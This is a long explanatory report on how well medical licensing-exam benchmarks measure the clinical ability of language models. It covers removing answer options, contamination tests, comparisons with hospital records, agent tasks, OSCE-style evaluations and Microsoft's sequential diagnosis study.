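*From Small to Large*, the November 2026 study that also audited answer keys, tested fourteen models on 3,076 questions. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA, MedBullets (practice cases for the later USMLE Steps) and PubMedQA, whose questions about research abstracts are answered yes, no or maybe. The researchers then gave twelve of the models the 2,576 questions outside PubMedQA without the answer options. Accuracy fell by an average of 31 points, with drops of 24 to 40 points for individual models.

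| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 82.3% | 50.9% |

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this drop. With four options, a model that can answer 76% of the questions and guesses on the rest will score about 82%. Without the options it should still score 76%, so the other 25 points need a different explanation.

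Some questions make little sense without their options. One from MedMCQA begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", but many statements about that molar are true. Another asks for a tool used in gene editing, and the key is CRISPR. A model that answered "zinc-finger nucleases" would be right but would not match the key.

The models also seem to have written out less of their reasoning when the answer options were removed. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens (short pieces of text) per question with the options and about 530 without them. These counts include the instructions, but several models used fewer than 1,700 tokens in total with the same instructions, so most of the reduction must be in Qwen's own text. Its score fell by 37 points, one of the largest drops.

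The researchers infer that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures skill in using the options. They are probably right, but the experiment doesn't show how large that part is. People also find it harder to recall an answer than to recognize one, so doctors would lose points without the options too. The open format is still worth using, because doctors don't have four options to choose from when they see a patient. Removing the options also widened the gap between models. The larger model from each company led the smaller one by 10.1 points with the options and by 13.4 without them. A hospital that wants a small model for its own computers should look at both scores.

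Open answers need a judge, and the judge can introduce errors. In the Polish study, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1% on the open questions, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Medical experts marked a sample of answers from four other models. On 743 of these answers, Cohen's kappa between the experts and the judge was 0.65, and the published totals imply that they agreed on about 84%. The judge accepted 270 answers and the experts accepted 220, so the scores on open questions may be somewhat too high. The experts also rejected the question in 167 of their 1,200 assignments, even though the filters were meant to select questions that work without answer options.

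To learn why judges and experts disagree, a senior physician on the Polish team examined 71 cases in which seven other models had unanimously contradicted an expert. The models usually overlooked nonexistent medical terms and mistakes in parts of an answer that went beyond the question. They also tended to reject answers that fitted a valid but unintended reading of the question.

The judge in *From Small to Large*, Claude Sonnet 5, appears more reliable because an expert agreed with 49 of its 50 verdicts. But the expert was a veterinarian and saw each verdict before assessing it, whereas the Polish experts marked the answers independently.

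### Taking the question or the image away

If a model scores well above chance without seeing the question, the options must contain clues. Lasik and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues (2024) in which models that saw only the options beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 points. In the thyroid question, three of the five options are thyroid diseases, and Graves disease is the most common of them, so a model could choose it without reading about the patient. An options-only test is worth running on every category because it takes little effort and identifies questions whose distractors need rewriting.

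*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models with and without images on 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the right response when a necessary image is missing, but ordinary scoring counts it as a wrong answer.

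The team then replaced all four distractors with options from unrelated questions. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell to 20%. If the model had simply memorized the diagnosis for each question, it would still have chosen correctly. The clue must therefore have been in the original set of options, either as a pattern in how writers choose distractors or as a memorized answer that the full set of options triggered. With the images, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score to 90.9%, because the unrelated distractors were easy to rule out.

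When *Nature Medicine* published the work in June 2026, Topol (2026) listed GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models, so the results describe systems that newer ones have since replaced. The problem affects more than one benchmark, though. Marcus's *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* quotes a Stanford paper in which a model ranked first on a standard chest X-ray benchmark without access to any images.

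### How far counting clues can go

Even with the full case, a test-taker may be able to find the answer by simple association. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, measured how far this can go on 719 MedQA questions that ask for the most likely diagnosis. GPT-4o picked out five clues from each case, such as "double vision" or "drooping eyelid", without choosing an answer. A program then searched a huge collection of text and counted how often each diagnosis appeared near each clue. It scored each diagnosis *d* with

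score(d) = Σ log C(d, xᵢ) − (k − 1) × log C(d)

Here C(d, xᵢ) is the number of times diagnosis d appears near clue xᵢ, C(d) is the total number of times it appears, and k is the number of clues. The program adds a tiny constant to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The second term keeps diagnoses from scoring high merely because people write about them a lot. In one case, multiple sclerosis appears near "double vision" more than twice as often as Guillain-Barré syndrome does, but scores lower because it appears so much more often overall. The correct answer, myasthenia gravis, gets the highest score.

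This method ignores the order of events, the severity of symptoms and any connection between the clues. It still chose the right diagnosis in 46.7% of the questions, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. OLMo 7B, a language model trained on the same text, scored 44.1%. The method scored 44.5% with a different text collection, and LLaMA 65B scored 47.0%.

Both language models are old and weak, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna scores 94.7% on MedQA as a whole, which counting clues cannot explain. The similar accuracy of OLMo and clue counting also does not show that OLMo was counting clues. Both answered the same 24.8% of questions correctly, only slightly more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. Clue counting is most useful as a baseline. A benchmark designer can run it on each category and report separately the questions it answers correctly, since a model's correct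 answer to one of these is poor evidence of reasoning.

### Looking for signs of prior exposure

The most direct test for contamination is to search the training data for the exam questions, but few developers publish that data. A list of sources can't rule out contamination. Jia and colleagues note that MedQA is not among the documented sources of the text they used, but copies of its questions could still be on ordinary web pages in the collection. For most models, researchers have to look for signs of prior exposure in the model's behaviour.

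One way to test for prior exposure is to show the model only the answer options and ask it to reconstruct the question. In *From Small to Large*, success rates ranged from 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, and the models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct. These results do not establish that the models remembered the questions, because the judge accepted any question that tested the same knowledge, whatever its wording. A doctor shown the five options of the thyroid question could easily describe a patient with palpitations, weight loss and a swollen gland without having seen it before.

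Further checks suggest that the 7.4-point gap arises because easy questions are also easier to reconstruct. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 accepted reconstructions, agreed that 107 could be inferred from the options and textbook knowledge, and found none with a distinctive detail from the original. Among models given the same question, those that reconstructed it were no more likely to answer it correctly.

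The researchers also gave the models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked for the rest. One version of the prompt named the benchmark, which should help a model that has memorized it, but this did not change the average similarity between the completions and the original text. Near-verbatim completions were rare, with 10 in 2,160 attempts when the prompt named the benchmark and 4 when it did not.

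Lasik and colleagues used a quiz in which the model must pick the original wording of a question from among altered versions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the quiz gave estimated contamination of 17.5% to 18% for the spring 2015 exams and 13.5% to 18% for the spring 2026 exams. The model cannot have trained on the 2026 exams, because Bedi and colleagues were already testing it in early 2025. Either the quiz gives readings this high without contamination, or the 2026 exams reused old questions. In both cases, the quiz cannot show that the 2015 questions were absent from the training data.

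The team also searched the web for the LEK questions of autumn 2023. Of the 194 pages they retrieved, 169 contained the question and 36 also contained the correct answer. For the specialist exam, they found no page with both. Questions are much easier to find than their answers, so a test that looks only for familiar wording may mislead readers about how many answers a model was trained on.

### Why a negative result is weak evidence

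A model may have learned from a question without being able to repeat it. Its training data may include a translation, a paraphrase or a student's discussion of the answer, and a search for exact wording would miss all of these. Developers may also train models not to recite copyrighted text. Methods based on the probability that a model assigns to each word could detect weaker signs of exposure, but developers of closed models often do not reveal those probabilities.

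A negative result from a contamination test is more informative if the designer knows how sensitive the test is. The designer can measure this by training a copy of an open model on half of the questions and checking whether the test distinguishes that half from the other. If it doesn't, a negative result for another model provides very little evidence that the model is uncontaminated.

Using an exam held after the model's training avoids much of this problem. In the Polish study, scores on the English versions of the doctors' and dentists' exams did not visibly decline in the most recent sittings, which is some evidence against large-scale memorization. But some questions recur from one LEK to the next, so the model may already have seen part of a new exam. The new exam may also be harder or easier than earlier ones, and human candidates' results can again help to show this. If the model's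 score falls on the new exam but theirs do not, it becomes more plausible that prior exposure raised the model's earlier scores.

The designer needs a separate score for each year to make this comparison. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, the study of four models on the Japanese exam, used the 2019 and 2025 exams, and its combined accuracy does not show whether the models did better on the older one. Models may also have seen the questions in a newer benchmark. All fourteen models in *From Small to Large* scored lower on MedBullets, whose questions date from 2022 onwards, than on the older MedQA. However, the MedBullets questions were online before the models came out, and there are no human results to show whether they are harder than those in MedQA.

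A model with web access can look up answers to even the newest questions. *Beyond the Pass Mark*, an early comparison of ChatGPT and Bing on the Japanese exam, excluded 14 of 295 questions because Bing had cited the website where the answer was posted. *From Small to Large* recommends releasing new questions on a fixed schedule and reporting separate scores for those released after a model's training ended.

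Even convincing evidence of low contamination would not establish medical competence. Jia and colleagues cite a test about an invented organ, on which language models scored 64% and physicians 27%. No medical knowledge of the organ could have helped, so the models must have relied largely on the wording of the questions and options. Contamination does not prove incompetence either, since a model may understand a question it has seen before, and human candidates also practise on past papers. The strongest written test would use new questions without answer options and have doctors answer them under the same marking rules.

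## Checking exam scores against clinical work

Even new questions without answer options describe tidy cases on paper. Researchers who give the same models both an exam and clinical work can look for two relationships. Within one model, they can check whether right answers about pulmonary embolism go with right decisions about patients who have one. Between models, they can check whether the model with the higher exam score also does better on patients' records. A hospital choosing between two models needs the comparison between models.

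### Matching exam questions to hospital records

Alaa and colleagues tested both relationships with MedQA and the electronic records of a large academic medical centre. They classed the correct answer to each question as a drug or a diagnosis and looked up its code in a standard medical vocabulary. They used that code to find ten progress notes (doctors' regular updates on a patient) in which the doctor had listed the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". The models then had to reach the doctor's decision without a list of options.

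The team's main measure, α, is the share of matched cases a model gets right among those whose exam question it answered correctly. If exam answers predicted clinical decisions perfectly, α would be close to 100%. The table's last column can be calculated from the other three but is not in the paper.

| Model | MedQA | Records | α: records, after a right exam answer | Records, after a wrong exam answer |
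|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLLama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

The calculation assumes that the exam and record figures cover the same questions. PMY MedLLama answered 75% of the questions correctly and got 45% of the cases matched to them right. Its success rate on the cases matched to the other 25% must therefore be:

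(0.36 − 0.75 × 0.45) / 0.25 = 0.09

Rounding in the published figures could move these results by up to about four points.

A model's exam answers seem to give real information about which conditions that model can handle. For five of the seven models, α is at least 17 points higher than accuracy on the cases that follow wrong answers. Alaa and colleagues instead compare α with accuracy on all the records, find that it is only 1 to 14 points higher, and conclude that a right exam answer does not strongly predict success on similar patients. The cases that follow wrong answers make a fairer comparison, because the full set of records already includes the cases that follow right answers. Still, a right exam answer is far from a guarantee, since even the best model failed on 44% of the matched cases that followed one.

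Across the seven models, the MedQA and record columns are almost uncorrelated (−0.06). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.72, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. Several of the models also appear, from their names, to be related to Llama, and all seven are old.

GPT-4 strongly affects this result. Its drop from 71% to 28% is the biggest in the table, but it often gave no answer when given the real notes. A model that answered half of the cases and got 56% of those right would also score 28%. Without GPT-4, the correlation rises to 0.18, which is still weak.

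Matching by code is crude too, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge. If the correct answer to a question is metformin, the question is matched to notes in which a doctor listed metformin in the plan. But the question may be about when kidney failure makes the drug unsafe, and the doctor may simply have renewed a prescription. This method also treats the doctor's decision as the right answer, although another doctor might reasonably have decided differently.

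### What the notes contain and the questions leave out

Alaa and colleagues also compared the content of the questions and the notes. They sorted both into 15 clinical situations, such as diagnosis, managing treatment and weighing side effects, and used software to count the medical concepts in each text. MedQA had too much diagnosis and too little treatment, and its vignettes contained far fewer concepts than the notes.

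A designer can correct the balance between diagnosis and treatment by sampling questions differently. The number of concepts in each question is harder to correct because question writers leave out whatever the candidate doesn't need. In the thyroid vignette, nearly every detail counts for or against one of the options. A real note on the same woman might also mention an old knee injury, three unrelated drugs and last year's normal chest X-ray, and the reader would have to work out what matters.

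*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 cases from electronic consultations, in which a doctor writes to a specialist for advice and the specialist replies from the record alone. Doctors then wrote 1,000 variants that changed details of the cases without changing the right advice. Every model did worse on the variants.

The study also found that, in tests up to June 2026, the models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% if the doctor had done nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test that the patient needed. Single-best-answer questions can't detect omissions like these because the candidate picks only one option from five and has no second action to forget.

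### From single questions to whole cases

A patient usually needs several right decisions in a row. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of each other, it completes five steps without a mistake in only 59% of cases:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Mistakes may not be independent. If each case has five questions, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly could handle anywhere from 50% to 90% of cases perfectly. It would handle 90% if all its mistakes fell in the same patients, and 50% if no patient had more than one mistake.

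Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, measured both rates on 189 cases, with 473 questions in total, from the Chinese licensing exams of 2017 to 2021. Each case has one vignette followed by two to four questions, and a model passes only if it answers all of them correctly. The expected rate in the table assumes that mistakes are independent.

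| Model | Questions correct | Cases correct | Cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The observed and expected rates nearly match, so multiplication explains the drop. Cha and colleagues interpret it as a decline in performance when models face several interdependent questions, but their experiment can't show that, because they submitted each question in a separate conversation and the model never saw its earlier answers. A doctor who got 90% of the questions right, with mistakes spread in the same way, would get just as many cases wrong. The same arithmetic explains why larger models have a smaller gap. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 answered 74.4% of the questions correctly, which implies about 48% of cases, and it got 48.1%.

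The case rate is the better number to report because it is closer to what a patient experiences, but it may still overstate how well a model would do in practice. A physician judged that in 156 of the 189 cases, later questions build on earlier ones, for example by referring to a diagnosis. When the exam supplies the diagnosis, a model that missed it can still answer the later questions correctly. In a real consultation, it would choose a treatment for the wrong disease. A designer can measure the difference by running each case twice, once with the correct earlier answers supplied and once with the model's own.

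### Carrying out tasks in a record system

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps with software tools. The 100 tasks come from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford, with patient details altered to protect privacy. The agent works in a copy of a record system, where it has to search for results and notes, interpret them, place orders or prescriptions, and write up the plan. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks.

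Each task has checkpoints, with 670 across all tasks. A program can check the record system to see whether the agent created an order with the right drug, dose and frequency. A language model grades much of the reasoning and documentation. The table shows some of the 12 models, each of which attempted every task three times.

| Model | Tasks completed, average run | Completed in all three runs | Tool calls per task |
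|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 35.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 6.0% | 3% | 30.4 |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1% | 16.7 |

These results date from May 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The completion rates are also low in large part because an agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task. Tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average, so an agent with an independent 89% chance of passing each one would complete only about 46% of tasks. GPT-5.5's actual checkpoint pass rate is probably below 89%, because failures tend to cluster in hard tasks.

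GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks in all three runs. If every task were equally hard for it, its average success rate of 46.3% would put that figure at about 10% (0.463 × 0.463 × 0.463). It was therefore more reliable on some tasks than on others, which the average doesn't show.

Averaged over the models, about half of all failed checkpoints were failures of clinical reasoning. Liu and colleagues examined GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 more closely and found that wrong conclusions were rare. More often, the agents were broadly right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. In many of their failures to act, they wrote the correct action in the note but never placed the order. Claude Opus 4.6 also described a patient as not taking a certain kind of stomach drug when the record listed one. A written exam tests none of this, because the vignette supplies the facts and the examinee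 doesn't have to place orders.

The 46% figure is not the share of a doctor's work that GPT-5.5 could do. All the models used the same simple agent software, and a hospital's own system might help them more or less than that software did. The main comparison is also between models, so it doesn't show how many checkpoints a busy doctor would miss.

### From guideline recall to a laboratory report

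A Chinese benchmark published in November 2026 tests recall and use of medical evidence side by side. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, wrote 1,536 items at three levels:

- 319 single-best-answer questions about what a guideline recommends
- 852 short scenarios that state the clinical question and supply the facts needed to answer it
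- 365 complete laboratory reports from real patients, with little background and no stated problem

Doctors wrote separate marking criteria for the scenarios and reports. Each medical claim in the criteria links to a passage in a guideline or other source, so a reader who disputes a mark can look up the passage that supports it. An answer with a safety-critical error gets no points.

All ten models scored between 97.5% and 99.7% on the guideline questions, a difference of at most seven questions. They earned between 29% and 66% of the points on the scenarios and between 18% and 45% on the laboratory reports. The table gives the scores and ranks of five of the models.

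| Model | Scenarios | Laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 65.8% (1st) | 37.4% (2nd) |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 45.3% (2nd) | 25.2% (7th) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 44.8% (3rd) | 21.3% (9th) |
| Kimi-K3 | 44.2% (4th) | 34.5% (3rd) |
| OpenEvidence | 36.3% (7th) | 44.7% (1st) |

Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.19, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.73. Ten models are too few to establish whether the rankings agree. The guideline scores are too close together to predict either ranking.

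The fall from 98% to below 45% exaggerates the gap between having medical knowledge and applying it. On the laboratory reports, models earned 77% of the points for noticing the relevant findings but only 16.5% for matching them to evidence. To earn the matching points, a response had to state the rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline. The instructions asked only for an interpretation of the case, so a model could reach the right conclusion and still miss those points. Longer answers also scored higher, by about 6 points per 1,000 characters in the two models tested. These scoring effects less easily explain the 16% for recommending next steps, although the team did not measure how doctors would score on the same reports.

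### Where exam rankings hold and where they fail

MedHELM allows a comparison across many kinds of work. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines 37 benchmarks, including MedQA, to cover 121 tasks that clinicians helped define. The tasks fall into five categories: clinical decision support, writing notes, communicating with patients, research, and administration. Thirteen of the benchmarks are new, and 12 of those use electronic health records. A model's win rate is the share of its head-to-head comparisons with the other models that it wins.

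| Model | MedQA | Win rate, all benchmarks | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 66% | 0.61 |
| o3-mini | 92% | 66% | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 63% | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 63% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85% | 43% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 37% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 30% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 23% | 0.57 |

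Across these nine models, MedQA scores have a correlation of about 0.85 with the overall win rate, much higher than in the study by Alaa and colleagues. MedQA and a few other exam sets count towards the win rate, which raises the correlation slightly. The correlation is about 0.74 with note writing, 0.60 with patient communication and 0.43 with administration. GPT-4o mini had the lowest MedQA score but did as well as the overall leaders in administration. Nine models are too few to be sure that these correlations really differ, but a weaker one for administration makes sense because booking appointments and assigning billing codes require little of what a licensing exam tests.

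The overall correlation comes mainly from the difference between strong and weak models. Among the five with the highest win rates, it falls to about 0.2. GPT-4o had the second-best MedQA score but came fifth overall, while DeepSeek-R1 tied for first with a lower MedQA score. A hospital in 2025 could therefore have used exam scores to choose o3-mini over Gemini 1.5 Pro, but not to choose among the leading five.

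That limited use is disappearing. Newer models have overtaken all nine, and by 5 February 2026 GPT-5 led MedHELM's public ranking with a win rate of 70.3%, according to Good Judgment Open (2026), a forecasting site. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* now marks the exam part as saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to tell models apart.

MedHELM's scores also have weaknesses. Three language models mark the open answers, and their agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement among clinicians was also poor, at 0.43, so the models did about as well as people. The check covered only 56 answers, and the preprint, *MedHELM* (2025), gives an interval from 0.10 to 0.69. Fifteen of the 22 subcategories contain only one benchmark.

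Whether specialized medical tools or general models perform better can also depend on the test. Wu and colleagues found that four clinical tools that look up medical sources made fewer severe errors than leading general models. OpenEvidence, one such tool, also led on the Chinese laboratory reports. But Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, describes a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which general models beat OpenEvidence and a competing tool on every test. A hospital that read only one of these studies could easily buy the wrong kind of product for its purpose.

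### Designing the comparison

To test whether an exam score predicts clinical work, a benchmark designer should first specify the clinical task and then choose the models. Once each model's score is reasonably precise, adding models helps more than adding patients. If the true correlation is around 0.6, ten models will typically give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, which is nearly useless, while thirty will give one from about 0.3 to 0.8. As with category scores, the designer should count closely related models as one and report the result for the leading models separately.

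The comparison should also separate the causes of any drop. Alaa and colleagues changed the format, the patient and the amount of irrelevant information all at once, so their experiment can't show which one hurt the models. A designer can change one at a time by testing each model on four versions of the same clinical problem:

1. the exam question with its options
2. the same question without options
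3. a short summary of a real patient with the same problem
4. that patient's full record

If most of the drop in score comes between the first two versions, the answer options were helping the model. If it comes between the last two, the model has trouble finding what matters in a long record, and better search software may help more than a better model.

Doctors should decide which patients match which question, rather than relying on codes, and should judge whether the recorded decision was right. The designer should also check whether the exam score predicts clinical work better than a general benchmark or the model's release date, since general ability alone could produce a high correlation between exam scores and clinical performance.

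### Whether benchmarks can do more than shortlist

Researchers disagree about how much even a well-checked benchmark can show. Some think it can only narrow the choice of models, and that the final choice must rest on studies in clinics. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* calls licensing-exam formats inadequate for predicting how models will work in clinical settings, because doctors make decisions over time, under uncertainty and as information changes. Zhao and colleagues accept this limit for their own benchmark, saying that only prospective studies in clinical settings can establish that a model is safe and benefits patients.

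Alaa and colleagues accept many of these criticisms but expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models and reproduce the results. Most researchers can't install a model in a hospital to study its effects, and simulated patients are also constructed tests that need validation. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish only how well each benchmark predicted the results. No patient data would leave the hospital, and developers would come to compete on the benchmarks that predicted results well in the most hospitals.

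The evidence favours the first view for decisions about patients, because none of these studies measured patient outcomes. For shortlisting models, the proposal by Alaa and colleagues is more useful, since the leading models' exam scores are now too close to 100% to separate them. Its main obstacle is the work, which hospitals would have to repeat as models change. A hospital can afford the computing, since running all of MedHELM cost between $805 and $1,850 per model, but matching patients to questions and reviewing old decisions would take many hours of doctors' time.

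## Testing clinical skills that a written exam leaves out

A hospital record shows what a doctor concluded, but seldom how the doctor got the information from the patient. Licensing bodies have tested this skill by watching candidates do it. A practical format does not guarantee that every score will predict how doctors later perform. In the Canadian practical exam, the communication score predicted later complaints, but the history-taking score did not. A benchmark designer who copies a practical exam therefore has to check which skills the copy still tests.

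### How examiners score an OSCE station

The actor at an OSCE station plays the patient the same way for every candidate, while an examiner fills in a checklist. With the thyroid patient, candidates might earn marks for asking about her weight, her eyes and whether she could be pregnant, for examining her neck, and for explaining the blood test without jargon. The examiner usually gives an overall grade too, because a candidate can earn most of the marks by asking questions quickly without listening to the answers.

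Many medical schools use the overall grades to set the pass mark, with a method called borderline regression. They plot every candidate's checklist score against the overall grade and fit a straight line. Suppose the grades run from 0 (fail) through 1 (borderline) to 3 (excellent), and the line for a 25-mark station is

checklist score = 9 + 4 × grade

The pass mark is the score the line predicts for a borderline candidate, here 13. If the station is unusually hard, checklist scores fall at every grade, and so does the pass mark. A benchmark that keeps the checklist but drops the overall grade cannot set a pass mark this way.

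### The case simulations in Step 3

The computer-based cases in USMLE Step 3 test how well a candidate manages a patient over time. The candidate reads about a patient, types orders into a blank field and moves a simulated clock forward. Results arrive after a realistic delay, and the patient improves or deteriorates. The scoring compares the candidate's actions with what experts consider good management, so dangerous, unnecessary or late actions lower the score.

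USMLE lists mostly the same competencies for these simulated cases as for the multiple-choice questions, but adds watching for the return of a disease. The larger difference is that the cases can show what an examinee failed to do, which single-best-answer questions miss. But the software supplies the patient's history as text, so the examinee still doesn't have to talk to anyone.

### MedQA-CS

In *MedQA-CS*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the American practical exam, Step 2 Clinical Skills, as a benchmark. They took 44 practice cases from a public website, had ChatGPT paraphrase part of the text, and asked medical experts to check the result. The old exam used only 12 cases to decide whether a student passed, so 44 is not small by comparison, although few of them cover paediatrics or psychiatry.

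One language model plays the student and another plays the examiner. The student model receives what a candidate would read on the door, such as a 46-year-old man's chest pain and vital signs, and then does four written tasks. The table shows the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best average of the models tested but is now long out of date. The last two columns show how well three human experts' marks correlated with each other, and how well GPT-4's marks as examiner correlated with the experts' average.

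| Part | What the student model writes | Score out of 100 | Experts with each other | GPT-4 with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | The next question to the patient | 72.0 | 0.77–0.89 | 0.90 |
| Physical examination | Which examinations to do, and why | 49.0 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.92 |
| Closure | A summary, a plan and replies to the patient's fears | 77.6 | 0.86–0.89 | 0.47 |
| Diagnosis | Possible diagnoses with supporting findings | 50.8 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.78 |

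In the history part, the model gets a mark for each question that matches one in the case's question bank and does not repeat an earlier one. It gets nothing for a sensible question that isn't in the bank. In the physical examination part, the model loses marks for unnecessary examinations, and two very small models scored below zero. The task tests whether a model knows to listen to the heart, but not the skill needed to hear a murmur.

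Closure is the part closest to bedside manner. One patient asks whether he is having a heart attack and whether he is going to die, and the examiner marks both the content and the compassion of the reply. GPT-4 was a poor examiner of this part. Yao and colleagues suggest that closure is more subjective than the other parts, but the three experts agreed with each other about it almost as well as they did about diagnosis, so it is more likely that they noticed something GPT-4 missed. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus agreed with the experts better (0.76 and 0.75), but the experts seem to have marked only ten cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

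Designers should report the average difference between the examiner's marks and the experts' marks, as well as the correlation. An examiner that gave every student 20 marks more than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

The best average, 62, is hardly comparable with the scores above 90 on MedQA, because it measures matches with a list rather than correct answers. Yao and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the difference that clinical skills are harder for models than knowledge. Without marks for human students, nobody can say whether 62 would be a pass. Comparisons on the same scale are more informative: OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama 3 with extra medical training, scored 24 on history-taking, while the ordinary Llama 3 scored 38. Medical training of this kind had raised scores on exam questions, but Yao and colleagues think it made the models lose the ability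 to follow complicated instructions.

An evaluation that uses people can copy an OSCE more closely. Sun and colleagues describe one in which patient actors and specialists rated consultations by AMIE, a conversational medical system from Google. The rating scales drew partly on the criteria of the British practical exam. Such conversations have no standard answer, so they are also less exposed to contamination. This kind of evaluation costs far more than a script that calls two models, which is presumably why most benchmarks don't use actors.

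### Microsoft's sequential diagnosis study

Microsoft's SDBench is the benchmark most like the Step 3 simulations. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025, preprint) described the method, and *Science* published the study on 22 October 2026.

The hard cases are 304 puzzles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or AI system being tested sees two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, but it can give only one diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case and releases only the information that each question or test would produce. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work", so tests have to be ordered by name.

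The published cases often lacked results for tests that a player might reasonably request. Replying "not available" gave the player a clue, because it implied that the real doctors had not pursued that line of investigation. The gatekeeper therefore invents a result that fits the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, including both real and invented results. They flagged eight and judged that none gave away the diagnosis.

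Another model scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would stay largely the same. In the preprint, in-house physicians also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five, usually because it had been too strict.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the panel, the same model asked the patient about hand sanitizer and reached the right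 diagnosis for $795.

In the final study, MAI-DxO named the right diagnosis in 83% of the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. Physicians did so in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes de-identified hospital records as a second source of cases besides the journal.

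These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, and they are good evidence that an AI system can decide what to find out next, an ability that a finished vignette never tests. Much of this ability comes from the underlying model. In the preprint, o3 alone solved 78.6% of the hard cases, and the most accurate version of the panel solved 85.5%.

The systems did slightly better on the preprint's 56 held-out cases, which were the newest, than on the whole set. Most of those 56 appeared after the models' training had ended, so this result weakens the concern that the systems were recalling published cases from memory.

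The preprint's comparison with physicians favored the model because it forbade the physicians to use references, and access to references raised their score by 14 points. The physicians were also generalists. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or whole teams would normally handle such cases. That objection applies less to the emergency set, but the 47% there is puzzling, because emergency doctors who misunderstood half their patients would be unlikely to keep their jobs. The explanation may partly be that their main task is to decide who needs treatment now and who can go home, which they can often do well without the final diagnosis.

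### What simulated cases leave out

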